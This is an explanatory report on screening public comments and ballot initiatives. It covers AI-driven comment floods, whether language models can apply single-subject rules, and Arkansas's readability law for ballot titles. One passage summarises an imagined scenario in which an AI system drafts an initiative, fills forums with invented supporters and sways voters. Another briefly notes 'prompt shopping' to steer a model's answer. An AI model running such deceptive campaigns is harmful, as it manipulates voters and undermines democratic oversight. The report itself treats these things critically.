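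Sorting can help officials cope with a genuine rise in participation, but the rise isn't a fault to correct, and no analysis of the text would justify turning people away because there are too many of them. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* adds that where two sides are competing, AI helps each person who uses it but increases the burden on everyone as both sides send more. The organisation recommends tracking how much demand there is and what people are asking for.

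The harm from fake or duplicate comments depends on how much weight officials give to the number of comments. Federal agencies have no duty to weigh that number, and Prasad found in *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* that agencies review mass campaigns in detail but seldom make substantive changes because of them. A local board that usually gets five emails is probably easier to influence with 20,000.

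### Alternatives that do not judge content

**Identity checks** target comments sent under false names. The South Coast district is considering a secure comment portal. A captcha, which Regulations.gov already uses, tests only whether the sender is human. It might have slowed the 19-year-old's software, but it would not stop a person from typing in someone else's name. Stronger checks put off people with reason to be careful, such as a nurse criticising her own hospital or an undocumented immigrant commenting on a census rule. An agency can verify a name without publishing it, but the commenter then has to trust the agency.

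The timing of confirmation also matters. If the district had accepted only the emails confirmed by the 172 people it contacted afterwards, it would have kept two. Some of the people who never replied had probably written the emails sent in their names, and a confirmation link sent on submission would exclude fewer of them.

Signature thresholds suit petitions and initiatives. The UK requires a petition to have five supporters before staff check it, which takes the petitioner little effort. High thresholds favour people who can pay to collect signatures, and thresholds of any size make little sense for comments, because an engineer may be the only person who has spotted a mistake.

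**Fees** deter amateurs more than industries. A $1 fee per comment in 2017 would have cost the 19-year-old $7.7 million and tripled the broadband group's bill to $12.7 million, which a national industry could still afford. Even a small fee would matter to poorer commenters, and some people can't easily pay online. Indiana now lets agencies charge people from other states for records requests and give residents priority. Transparency advocates fear that such rules will also burden journalists and researchers.

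**Random sampling** takes little staff time and gives every submission the same chance of being read. If staff read a random 1,000 out of 100,000 comments, they can estimate the share in favour to within about three percentage points. A point made by 300 people has a 95% chance of appearing in that sample, but a point made by only one person has a 1% chance. Sampling therefore works for measuring opinion but will probably miss a single important comment. It also doesn't filter out fakes. Roughly four in five comments in a sample from the 2017 docket would have been fake.

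**More staff** would place no direct burden on proposers, but good screeners take time to train. The House drafting office increased its number of lawyers by 59% over three two-year Congresses, and their average experience fell by 22%. Its experienced lawyers have to train the newcomers as well as draft bills. Hiring works better for a petitions office with a steady workload than for an agency that gets one enormous docket every few years.

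Confirming senders and grouping duplicates would have dealt with much of what went wrong in 2017 and in Southern California, and neither requires a model that can reject submissions.

### Altman's scenario of AI-driven initiatives

*The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes an imagined 2029 campaign in an unnamed European country. An AI model detects public anxiety about immigration and the economy, and drafts a "legally airtight" initiative for mass deportations. It directs volunteers to likely signers and fills online forums with invented supporters, while a fake recording of a politician circulates. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Altman calls the scenario fictional but plausible.

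He argues that the cost of lawyers and organisers used to limit initiatives to fairly well-organised groups. If AI removes that cost, he expects more initiatives, less public debate about each one, and civil society groups that are too slow to respond.

Parts of this have already happened. Silveira e Silva describes AI-generated text that became law in Brazilian states and cities. Advocacy firms sell AI tools for personalising messages, and campaigns have used real people's names without their consent. Altman also cites a fabricated recording from Slovakia's 2023 election. But in the House drafters' experience, AI-drafted text is far from "legally airtight", at least when it comes from the assistants that congressional offices have been using.

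The rest is conjecture, including the idea that one AI system could run an initiative from first draft to victory, or collect the signatures in days. Software can help volunteers choose which doors to knock on, but residents still have to sign. Online signing would weaken that protection. Altman's two examples of rushed votes, in Qatar in 2024 and Hungary in 2025, were organised by governments, so they are poor evidence of what citizens would do with AI.

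Most of his remedies leave the content of initiatives alone. He proposes a waiting period between qualifying for the ballot and the vote, penalties for fake AI campaigns, and labels on AI-made political material, though he admits people can remove the labels. The waiting period would delay honest campaigns as well.

If AI makes initiatives easier to draft, screeners would probably see the increase before voters did. Proponents in Colorado already file hundreds of initiatives in a cycle. With AI they could file thousands of variants, and the title board could not hold a hearing on each. A limit on how many versions one sponsor may file would be simpler than an AI screener, though it would hurt sponsors who file variants because they can't predict which wording the board will accept.

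## Can a model apply a single-subject rule?

If AI drafting brought Colorado's title board thousands of variants, a model that could tell whether each one kept to a single subject would save a lot of time. A current model could probably apply the rule more consistently than judges do. It is harder to say whether its answers would be right, because courts and scholars disagree about what the rule is for, and each view gives the model a different task.

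### The rule and its two aims

California's constitution keeps any initiative "embracing more than one subject" off the ballot, and most other states' rules are similarly short. Marshfield (2026), in *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative*, counts 24 initiative states, two fewer than New America does, and finds the rule in 18 of them. His count predates North Dakota's vote in June. None of the constitutional provisions defines a subject. Oregon's also allows "matters properly connected therewith", and Oklahoma's refers to one "general subject", but these phrases do little to clarify what counts as one subject.

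Courts usually say the rule is meant to prevent logrolling and riding. Logrolling combines proposals that would each fail alone, so that the supporters of each carry the other. Riding gets an unpopular item through by attaching it to a popular one. In *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process*, Gilbert (2006) treats riding as a separate and more threatening practice. In a logroll each group gets something in return for its vote, but voters who accept a rider get only what they could have had without it. Courts also say the rule keeps measures understandable, although Marshfield finds that this aim seldom decides a case.

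In 1994, Florida's Supreme Court objected to an initiative that would have restored the Everglades and made the sugar industry pay for it. The court thought restoration was "politically fashionable" but that many voters might not want one industry to bear the whole cost. This looks like a rider, but the court called it logrolling, a confusion Marshfield finds in other cases too. The court was also guessing, since judges rarely know what voters think of each part of a measure.

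Marshfield doubts that the rule was ever meant to stop all such combinations. He found 63 state constitutional conventions whose surviving debates mention it. In the early nineteenth century, state legislatures spent most of their time on laws for particular people and places, such as divorces, company charters and grants to single towns. Legislators traded votes to pass these laws, and states adopted the rule largely to stop that trade. Ohio extended it to initiatives in 1912, assuming that citizens should face the same limits as legislators. On this history, the rule was meant to stop private and local favours, not coalitions of voters behind a statewide policy.

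### How broad is a subject?

A screener can make any two provisions share a subject by describing it broadly enough, and can split almost any provision in two by describing it narrowly enough. Montana's Supreme Court pointed out that an initiative to "improve Montana's government" could amend nearly every part of the state constitution and still have one subject. Colorado's title board found one subject in Initiative #158, whose two parts both concerned state fees, but the Colorado Supreme Court found two.

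State courts have developed different tests for whether a measure's provisions belong together. California's courts ask whether the provisions are "reasonably germane" to one another, Washington's look for "rational unity", and Florida's require "oneness of purpose". Massachusetts courts ask whether a reasonable voter could accept or reject the whole petition as "a unified statement of public policy". Some of these tests are stricter than others, both in wording and in practice, but none specifies how broadly a judge should describe the subject.

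Florida's Supreme Court has applied the single-subject rule very strictly. In 1998 it found two subjects in an initiative that barred any "law or contract" from limiting a patient's choice of health care provider, because a voter might want to restrain the government but not private agreements. Two years later it rejected a ban on preferential treatment that covered five characteristics (race, sex, color, ethnicity and national origin) in public education, employment and contracting. Taken to its conclusion, that reasoning would require 15 separate initiatives, one for each characteristic in each of the three areas.

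The same court then ruled on two initiatives on one day in March 2006 (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010, *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule*). It struck down a plan for a redistricting commission, partly because it considered state and federal redistricting separate subjects, but upheld a measure against both same-sex marriage and civil unions because both parts concerned marriage. A Georgia court found two subjects in a very similar marriage measure, though that state's Supreme Court later reversed that ruling.

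Judges themselves have complained about the rule. Justice Linde of Oregon thought it "so meaningless" that judges could hardly avoid reacting to the merits of each measure. Justice Coats of Colorado saw "an unmistakable lack of uniformity" in his own court's decisions.

### A bundle can pass when both parts would fail

Suppose three voters, A, B and C, consider two proposals, X and Y. The numbers are each voter's gain or loss compared with the status quo.

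| Voter | X alone | Y alone | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| C | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Result | Fails 2–1 | Fails 2–1 | Passes 2–1 |

Only A supports X and only B supports Y, so each proposal fails alone. Together the proposals pass, because A and B each gain more from their own proposal than they lose from the other's. C loses 10, and the three voters as a group are worse off by 4. Courts have this kind of result in mind when they object to logrolling.

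Hasen and Matsusaka give an example with different numbers. The first voter gains 100 from X and loses 1 from Y, the second loses 1 from X and gains 100 from Y, and the third loses 1 from each. Again both proposals fail 2–1 alone and pass 2–1 together, but the voters as a group now gain 196. A single-subject rule that splits the bundle prevents a loss in the earlier example and a large gain in this one. The two cases differ in how strongly people feel, which can't be determined from the text of the measure or a count of yes and no votes.

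A combination can also reflect what the majority wants without being much of a bargain. Marshfield imagines an abortion measure in a state where 49% of voters want to keep strict limits, 41% want legal abortion only up to viability, and 10% want no limits at all. A measure that protects abortion up to viability passes with 51%. The 10% prefer this measure to the status quo, and it is also what the median voter wants. A strict court could still say that it forced the 10% to accept a restriction they oppose.

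### Asking voters whether the parts belong together

Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert proposed defining a subject by voters' preferences instead of the measure's text. If most voters can decide whether they want one part without knowing whether the other will pass, their preferences are separable and the measure has two subjects. If their view of one part depends on the other, the measure has one subject. Judges would rely mainly on polls to determine this. For example, many people might support a new tobacco tax only if the money went to preschools, so a measure containing both would pass the test. In the table, A wants X whether or not Y passes, and the other voters' preferences are separable too, so the test would keep the bundle off the ballot.

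Hasen and Matsusaka object that the test would block good bundles along with bad ones. They also argue that it would do little to make measures clearer, since it would forbid a simple measure that closed schools on Lincoln's birthday and built a library, but allow a very complicated one whose parts depended on each other. They distrust the polls too, because pollsters can change the result by rewording a question, and campaigners would have a reason to advertise that two issues were really one. On a topic few people follow, such as redistricting, the answers might mean very little.

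In *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka*, Cooter and Gilbert (2010) accept that some logrolls are beneficial but argue that the average one is harmful. Legislators can bargain until a package suits most of them, but tens of thousands of voters can't, and the sponsors who assemble an initiative don't represent them. They add that "majority will" may be meaningless when a measure covers several issues, because majorities can prefer one package to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A single issue usually has a median position that beats the alternatives.

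Neither side offers data on how often bundled initiatives do harm. Cooter and Gilbert have a theory of why bundles should be harmful on average, and their critics have no such theory for the opposite view. But a theory about the difficulty of bargaining is weak support for taking a measure away from voters. Voters may also cope better with bundles than the theory suggests. Marshfield cites a study of five complex California insurance initiatives in which voters used simple cues, such as who supported each measure, to vote in line with their preferences. The poll on Proposition 22 shows that voters don't always manage this.

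Separability may be hard to measure even with honest polls. Hodge's *Separable Preferences and Referendum Elections* describes separable preferences as mathematically rare and sensitive to small changes. A voter can rank the four possible outcomes of a two-part measure in 24 ways, not counting ties, and only eight of those rankings are separable. Voters don't choose their rankings at random, so this doesn't show that separable preferences are rare in practice. But a slight change in a voter's opinion of one combination can change the answer to the legal question.

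### How judges have voted

Matsusaka and Hasen also studied how judges apply the rule, and summarized the results in *Judges’ Political Preferences Seem to Explain Voting in Single Subject Cases*, a 2011 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They collected 765 votes in 154 cases between 1997 and 2006, from appellate and supreme courts in five states. They classified each initiative as conservative, liberal or neither, and each judge as a Democrat or a Republican, using the appointing governor's party if they had nothing more direct. They counted a judge as agreeing with an initiative if a Democrat was voting on a liberal measure or a Republican on a conservative one, and as disagreeing otherwise.

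The table shows how often judges voted to uphold an initiative against a single-subject challenge.

| States | Judge agreed with the initiative | Judge disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained enforcement (California, Washington) | 88.3% | 80.6% |
| Aggressive enforcement (Colorado, Florida, Oregon) | 83.2% | 41.1% |

The gap is about 8 percentage points in the restrained states and 42 in the aggressive ones. It remained after Matsusaka and Hasen adjusted for factors such as the length of the measure, the level of the court and the time until the judge's next election. Strict enforcement halved the chances of initiatives that judges probably didn't like, but made almost no difference to those they probably did.

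Party is a crude measure of a judge's views, and five states over one decade are a small sample of legal cultures. The judges may also have acted in good faith, since a person who dislikes a measure may sincerely see two subjects where a supporter sees one. But it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for a gap this large that appears only where the courts enforce the rule strictly.

The law still has some influence on judges. Gilbert (2011), in *Does Law Matter?*, used surveys to estimate how many subjects each measure contained and compared the counts with judges' votes. A judge was 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the measure with the highest count than in the one with the lowest. Ideology also mattered, especially when a measure was politically prominent or the law was unclear. So judges probably respond to something in the measures that ordinary people can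 also see, and rely on their politics in close cases, which are the ones where a title board would most want help.

### What the model would be measuring

If an office asks a model "Does this initiative have one subject?" without saying how to interpret the single-subject rule, the answer will depend on whichever interpretation the model applies. The office would do better to specify one itself, and there are at least three to choose from.

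A model could measure how closely the parts of the text are related. Software can convert each provision into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and calculate the distance between the lists. Alternatively, a language model can name the narrowest subject that covers every provision and rate how natural that subject is. Both methods treat a subject as a topic, which fits the lenient tests in California and Washington fairly well. Someone would still have to decide how much distance to allow. Relatedness also has little to do with logrolling. Provisions for road projects in two different towns may read almost identically, yet trading support for local projects is the classic form of logrolling.

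A model could instead predict how the state's courts would rule, based on their past decisions. This treats the rule as meaning whatever judges say it means. Such predictions are useful to sponsors, who need to know whether a measure will survive before they pay for signatures and care little why a court would strike it down. They are much less suitable for an official screener, which would reject measures because judges had rejected similar ones, whether or not the judges had good reasons.

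The remaining candidate is Cooter and Gilbert's separability, estimated from surveys. A model could draft neutral questions and sort people's written answers. But somebody would first have to divide the measure into parts, which brings back the original difficulty. Florida's ban on preferential treatment might be one part, or three, or 15. Surveying voters on every measure would also be expensive. With 1,000 respondents per measure, Colorado's filings for 2026 would have required more than 400,000 interviews. An office could save money by having the model simulate voters' answers, but that only replaces a judge's guess about public opinion with a model's.

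The three approaches would often disagree. The table gives the likely answers for two hypothetical measures and the Florida health care initiative.

| Measure | Relatedness of the text | Prediction of rulings | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road projects in two distant towns | One subject | Depends on the state | Probably two |
| A tobacco tax to pay for preschools | Possibly two | Depends on the state | Probably one |
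| No limits on choice of health care provider by "law or contract" | One subject | Two in Florida | Unknown without a survey |

Marshfield's history suggests another task, looking for measures that benefit a particular company or place. He would have courts review those measures strictly and let any other initiative through if a rational theme connects its parts. A model might be quite good at spotting such benefits, because the question is more concrete. It could miss a benefit written in general terms, such as a tax break for "stadiums with more than 60,000 seats" in a state that has only one such stadium.

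### Learning from partisan rulings

An office might favor prediction because it is the easiest approach to test, since the model's answers can be compared with real decisions. But the judges study shows how a program could predict many decisions correctly without reading the initiative. Suppose judges in the aggressive states agreed with half the measures they saw and disagreed with the other half. A program that always predicted a vote to uphold would be right 62% of the time. A program that used only party, predicting a vote to uphold when the judge agreed with the measure and to strike it down when the judge disagreed, would be right 71% of the time.

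Leaving out the judges' names and parties would not necessarily fix this. About 70% of the judges in the study were Democrats, and 57% of the initiatives were conservative. A model trained on rulings from courts like these could learn that conservative measures tend to have more subjects, which would improve its score on past cases. If Republicans later took over the court, the model would keep applying the Democrats' leanings until someone retrained it, and would then start learning the Republicans' leanings.

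An office could train the model only on cases where judges of both parties agreed. That should remove much of the partisanship, but probably also many of the hard cases. The office could instead use rulings from the restrained states, where party mattered far less, but it would then be adopting those states' lenient version of the rule. That may well be a good idea, but it would change the law, and a legislature or court should make that change openly instead of leaving it to whoever picks the training data.

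Instructing a model to ignore politics and apply the precedents has a similar weakness. The precedents include the two Florida decisions of March 2006, and a model might reconcile them by inventing a distinction that the judges never had in mind.

### Do models give the same answer twice?

Language models have produced both very good and very bad results in research on legal interpretation. None of the experiments below used a single-subject case, so they are only indirect evidence.

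In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A passenger had been badly hurt in a car accident, and the judge had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped the relevant damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. In some versions the court sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. In others it sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard favouring the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, treated in the experiment as the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

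GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 for each version. The judges did so 52% of the time. Sympathy for either side made no clear difference to their decisions, but they seem to have disliked the cap on damages: 31% applied it, though the law required it in 46% of their cases. In the version where South Dakota's standard required capping a sympathetic plaintiff's damages, only about 18% of the few judges who had that version did so. GPT-5's results held up under other prompts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time.

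GPT-5's perfect score is impressive, and it suggests that a model might not count subjects according to taste. But the experiment's designers could score the South Dakota cases only because they had decided what the standard required. Posner and Saran doubt that this was the only reasonable reading, and note that some judges may have been using discretion that the standard gave them. Nobody can supply an answer key for a single-subject rule, so GPT-5's score doesn't show how it would apply one.

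Their earlier *Judge AI* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o, on an appeal in a war crimes case. The model agreed with human judges most of the time but followed precedent more closely than they did, as law students had in a similar experiment. Posner and Saran saw this as a reason not to use it as a judge yet. Following rules this closely might be an advantage in a screener, provided that the rules are clear enough to apply.

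Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, found much less stability. They asked 15 models about 138 short insurance disputes that depended on the ordinary meaning of a word or phrase, wording the question about each dispute in nine ways. One version asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no". Another reversed the options to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was not covered. A model that understood the question should have reached the same conclusion every time, but the models did so in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

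The figure makes the better models look worse than they were. Some of the nine versions of the question contained double negatives that would confuse people too, and many of the models were small. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. That would still be a poor record for a title board, since an applicant's result could depend on how a clerk phrased the question. Even when Purushothama and colleagues left out the four most troublesome versions, the models were unanimous in only a third of cases.

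They also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same disputes. With the best wording and a cut-off chosen to suit the data, GPT-4's answers matched the majority 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". An office that used a model of that quality to estimate voters' views on separability should expect many mistakes.

Other experiments from the same period had similar results. Posner and Saran describe one in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 to decide invented legal disputes. Some models changed their answers to up to half of the questions when asked again in identical words, even though the researchers had turned off the setting that adds randomness.

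The age of the models probably explains much of the difference between these results and GPT-5's. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little beyond basic training and read off the first word of each answer, so the models had no chance to reason. Posner and Saran found that the newest reasoning models followed the law best and that only older, non-reasoning ones did worse than the judges. The type of question also matters. GPT-5 had the briefs, the cases and a doctrine to apply, whereas the insurance disputes depended on how people use a word such as "accessory". Deciding what counts as one "subject" is more like the insurance disputes, even when a court has added a test.

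Newer models may therefore be far steadier than the 2025 results suggest, but they may not be steady on this rule. An office could check this easily by asking a model two questions about each past initiative, first whether its provisions are connected and then whether a voter might support one and oppose another. The first question encourages a broad description of the subject, and the second a narrow one. Both resemble tests that courts use, so if the model's conclusion changes with the question, the inconsistency may come from the rule rather than the model.

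This also makes abuse possible. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. With Initiative #158, two questions that would look fair to most people could have served opposite sides, since an opposing official could have asked whether the definition of "fee" raised a distinct issue and a supporter could have asked whether it helped to carry out the vote on fees.

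### Is a consistent answer good enough?

Consistency is valuable even when nobody can prove that an answer is right. Sponsors could run their drafts through a published model and revise them before spending money on signatures. Cooter and Gilbert make the same argument for their own test, which they expect to reduce litigation because sponsors would know how to comply. A state could reasonably prefer a somewhat arbitrary line that everyone can see to a panel of judges whose rulings depend so much on their politics.

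But a model can be consistent and still judge initiatives badly. Three of the models in the insurance experiment gave the same answer to the plainest version of the question in all 138 disputes. A model that applied Florida's reasoning about "law or contract" to every initiative would be perfectly consistent, but it would leave very few on the ballot. A model that reproduced a court's partisanship would also be consistent.

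The case for using a model is strongest under a lenient rule. Judges in California and Washington upheld most of the initiatives they reviewed, even though these were measures someone had thought worth challenging. If a title board only had to find a reasonable theme connecting the provisions, a model could probably identify the large majority of filings that pass easily, including near-copies of measures already approved, and the board could use its hearings for the rest. A mistaken approval would do limited harm, because opponents could still go to court.

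The board would need more help under a strict rule, and a model would be less able to give it. Gilbert's surveys suggest that the extreme cases are fairly clear, but in the cases between them the answer depends on how broadly someone describes the subject, and more computing power won't change that. The model could still list the ways an opponent might divide a measure, so that sponsors and the board could argue about them at the hearing.

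A model might also help with a remedy that Marshfield suggests, in which a court divides an initiative into separate ballot questions instead of striking it down. The model could draft the separate versions in minutes. Dividing a measure is less drastic than rejecting it, but it can still do harm. In Hasen and Matsusaka's example, two of the three voters want a pair of proposals, but each proposal would lose if voted on separately.

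## What happened when Arkansas required ballot titles to pass a readability formula?

The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 602* (2025) bars the state's attorney general from certifying a ballot title "with a reading level above eighth grade" on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates difficulty from the length of words and sentences. Unlike the single-subject rule, this rule can be applied with arithmetic alone. Sponsors can't collect signatures for a statewide initiative, or for a referendum asking voters to repeal a law the legislature has passed, until the attorney general has certified their title.

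A ballot title that scores too high on the formula fails automatically, however clear the attorney general thinks it is. The formula is not AI, and anyone can calculate it by hand. The governor approved the Act on 14 April 2025, and it took effect that day.

### How the formula works

Grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"I like Labrador retrievers" has four words and eight syllables, so its score is 0.39 × 4 + 11.8 × 2 − 15.59, or about 9.6. "I like golden retrievers" has one fewer syllable and scores 6.6. The attorney general, Tim Griffin, takes "above eighth grade" to mean 9.0 or higher, so only the second sentence would pass.

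Jennifer Waymack Standerfer, a lawyer who used to draft bills for the legislature, tried sentences like these on an online calculator while struggling to get her own ballot title under the limit (*Declaration of Jennifer Waymack Standerfer*, 2025). The table compares the scores she reported with those calculated by hand.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Score by hand | Score in the declaration |
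|---|---|---|---|---|
| I like golden retrievers. | 4 | 7 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| I hope the Arkansas Razorbacks make the college football playoffs this season. | 12 | 20 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| I like Labrador retrievers. | 4 | 8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| This measure amends the Arkansas Constitution. | 6 | 13 | 12.3 | 12.7 |

The differences are consistent with the calculator rounding the average number of syllables per word to one decimal place before multiplying it by 11.8. In the last sentence, 13 syllables over six words is 2.17, which rounds to 2.2 and gives a score of 12.7. The same rounding reproduces her other scores. It can change a result by up to 0.6 of a grade, which is enough to determine whether the football sentence passes.

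Long words raise the score much more than long sentences do. Adding one word to the average sentence raises it by 0.39, while adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word raises it by 1.18. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas points out in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that a text averaging two syllables per word can't score below 8.4, even if every sentence is a single word. The court also scored the First Amendment at 9.6.

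### Two measures that had to be rewritten

The first two measures to fail the test both sought to protect the initiative process from the legislature. One came from the League of Women Voters of Arkansas and an allied committee, Save AR Democracy. Griffin had already rejected two of their drafts when the Act took effect, and on 6 May he rejected a third, this time citing its reading level. Their lawyer submitted a new title the next day after testing it on several readability calculators. *Ballot Issue Group Tries Again to Meet New 8th Grade Reading Level* (Higgins, 2025) reprints the title with a score of 7.9. Griffin's office scored it at 8.5, down from 12.2, according to the legal website Ezel. Griffin made several small changes and certified it about two weeks after the rejection, according to Axios' *Push to protect ballot initiatives advances in Arkansas* (2025).

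Standerfer was drafting for the other group, Protect AR Rights. Her first draft followed the usual style for legislation and scored 144.9, which implies a single sentence of about 350 words. She broke it into short sentences before submitting it, which lowered the score to 10.7 by her calculator. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2025-037* (2025) scored the same title at 11.5 and rejected it. Her second submission scored 9.0 by her count and 9.3 by the Attorney General's.

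Griffin rejected that version too. Besides the problem with its score, the measure contradicted itself by requiring signatures from at least fifteen counties and also from no more than fifteen. Ezel's *AR Opinion No. 2025-046* (2025) treats this contradiction as the decisive defect. Standerfer corrected it and resubmitted the measure. In the Arkansas Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2025-056* (2025), Griffin scored the title at 9.2, made what he called "a few minor changes" to bring it under the limit, and certified his own version.

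| Measure | Decision in 2025 | Sponsor's score | Attorney general's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 6 May | Not reported | 12.2 | Rejected |
| League of Women Voters | 21 May | 7.9 | 8.5 | Changed and certified |
| Protect AR Rights | 2 June | 10.7 | 11.5 | Rejected |
| Protect AR Rights | 1 July | 9.0 | 9.3 | Rejected |
| Protect AR Rights | 28 July | 9.0 | 9.2 | Changed to score 8.9 and certified |

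The formula left Griffin with a good deal of discretion. He could edit a title that scored too high or send it back, and he did both with titles from Protect AR Rights. He explained that fixing the title that scored 11.5 would have meant writing a new one, which he considered the sponsor's job. The distinction is reasonable, and nothing in the record shows that he used it to favor anyone. But a sponsor whose title scored just above the limit depended on his willingness to edit it, and both groups ended up circulating a title that he had partly written.

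Neither measure reached the ballot in 2026, but not because of their reading level. The League's group collected too few signatures. The secretary of state, Cole Jester, threw out Protect AR Rights' signatures because the petitions carried the wrong name for the measure, according to News From The States' *Federal judge permanently blocks Arkansas laws restricting direct democracy process* (2026). The Act delayed the League by about two weeks. Protect AR Rights waited ten weeks from its first submission, partly because of the contradiction in its draft.

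### No official calculator

The Act specifies the formula "as it existed on January 1, 2025", but it doesn't name a program or give rules for counting. In court, the state's lawyers explained how to find the score in Microsoft Word. Standerfer couldn't work out how Griffin's office had reached its figures, and she said the office declined to discuss her measure outside its formal opinions.

Rounding probably explains the disagreement over the League's title. It has 238 words in 16 sentences, and a hand count gives about 1.55 syllables per word, for a score of roughly 8.5. Higgins reports a score of 7.9 from the same website that Standerfer used, which is what the site's calculator would show if it rounded the average down to 1.5. With one or two more syllables, the average would have rounded up to 1.6 and the score would have jumped to 9.1. A sponsor relying on that website could cut a word,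 see the score fall by more than a grade, and believe the title had become much easier to read.

Rounding alone can't explain the gap of 0.8 on Standerfer's first submission. That title contains "U.S.", and some programs may treat the periods as the ends of sentences. That would make the average sentence look shorter and lower the score.

The exact limit is also in some doubt. Griffin certified titles that scored 8.9 and about 8.5, but both would fail if a court decided that anything over 8.0 is "above eighth grade". The Arkansas Supreme Court has not ruled on this. The answer matters to anyone writing a title, because one grade amounts to about two and a half words per sentence.

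The legislature could have avoided nearly all of this by naming one program and stating the limit as a number. It would have been even easier to put the official calculator online so that sponsors could check drafts before submitting them.

### The state's defense

The law's purpose is easy to defend, since people who sign a petition or vote on a measure should be able to understand its title. The Arkansas Attorney General's *Defendants' Combined Response in Opposition to the Preliminary-Injunction Motions* (2025) cites a medical journal article for the claim that the average American adult reads at an eighth-grade level. Its main example of a title that needed the rule is the one for a 2016 medical marijuana amendment, which scored 18.1. It notes that other states use the same formula for insurance and medical documents, and argues that the burden can't be severe because every group in the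 lawsuit got a title certified.

Judge Timothy Brooks was not persuaded, because the state had no evidence that the 2016 title had confused anyone and the Arkansas Supreme Court had found that title fair at the time. He applied strict scrutiny for two reasons. The Act controls which words and sentences a sponsor can use, which he considered a severe burden on political speech. It also singles out petitions to change state law, since the limit doesn't apply to local measures or to measures proposed by the legislature. He concluded that the Act probably violated the First Amendment, and suggested that the state could publish its own explanations of measures at whatever reading level it liked.

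Brooks's point about evidence applies to both sides, since nobody tested whether voters understand a title better when it scores 8.9 instead of 11.5. The Act deserves some credit for Standerfer's short sentences, because she said it had forced her to abandon her normal drafting style. Few voters would have finished reading the version that scored 144.9. But most of the improvement over that version came from breaking up one enormous sentence, and a much looser limit would have achieved it.

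The exemption for the legislature is harder to defend. The Act's emergency clause calls for a "uniform approval process for all measures presented to voters", but the limit covers only titles that citizens submit. The title of the one amendment the legislature put on the 2024 ballot scored 19.3, and its title for an amendment on the next ballot scored 19.6. Even a one-sentence title the legislature wrote in 2010, for a right to hunt and fish, would fail, with a score of 12.3 on Standerfer's calculator.

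The state replied that this distinction depends on who is speaking, not on a measure's content. Brooks rejected that argument under the First Amendment. He also rejected a separate claim that the exemption violated the right to equal protection, because on that claim the state needed only a rational reason for the difference and could address part of a problem first. The exemption may be a bad idea even where it is legal, because legislators who had to get their own titles under 9.0 would have quickly discovered the trouble with the formula.

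### What the courts did to Act 602

Act 602 is still in force, although some news reports suggested that a judge had blocked it. Protect AR Rights challenged it by joining the League's existing lawsuit against other petition laws. The League and the state both opposed the group's request to join. Conduit News' *Judge allows groups to intervene in lawsuit challenging Arkansas direct democracy laws* (2025) reports that Brooks rejected their argument that the group lacked standing (an injury that the court could remedy).

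Griffin certified the group's title on 28 July, four days after it asked for an injunction and a day before his deadline to respond. The state then argued that the group no longer had standing, or that its claim was moot because there was nothing left to remedy. Brooks answered that standing depends on the situation when a case begins, when the group's title was still awaiting a decision. He agreed that the claim against Griffin was now moot. But he thought the secretary of state, who reviews petitions after sponsors hand in their signatures, might still reject the group's petition over its reading level.

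The preliminary injunction of 19 November 2025 was therefore very narrow. The order dismissed Griffin from the case and barred Jester from enforcing the Act against Protect AR Rights. It protected no other sponsor, and Griffin could still apply the limit to new titles. *Arkansas Laws Requiring Petition Signers to Show ID and Read Ballot Title* (Higgins, 2025) explained which groups each part of the order covered. *Judge issues injunction against Arkansas direct democracy laws* (News From The States) described the order more broadly, as temporarily blocking the reading-level law.

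Even that protection rested on a mistake about who enforces the Act. The state later pointed the court to another provision in the same section of the Arkansas code, which bars the secretary of state from counting a sponsor's failure to comply with the section against a petition when reviewing it. So Jester had no power to enforce the reading level, and an order against him would achieve nothing. On 30 June, Brooks dismissed the challenge to Act 602 as moot in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026). The dismissal was with prejudice, so the group can't bring the same claim against Jester again.

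Protect AR Rights argued that Griffin shouldn't be able to end a challenge simply by certifying the title, but it had failed to make that argument in 2025, and Griffin was no longer in the case.

The same ruling struck down several other petition laws, including the requirements that signers show photo ID and read the title or hear it read aloud. A final decision on 21 August 2026 also struck down a ban on paying canvassers by the signature and rules about where canvassers must live. The state said it would appeal. Neither decision struck down or upheld Act 602. Brooks's view that the act is probably unconstitutional could help a future sponsor, who would do best to sue the attorney general while a title is still pending or rejected.

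### A test that nonsense can pass

The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so a title would get the same score if its words were shuffled. Standerfer ran a Dr. Seuss book through her calculator and got a perfect zero, although much of the book is nonsense.

False statements can pass the readability formula as easily as true ones. One sentence in her second title read, "The government will notify registered voters before it rejects their signatures." Calculated by hand, its score is 12.3. Inserting "not" after "will" reverses the meaning but improves the score to 11.7, because "not" is a short word.

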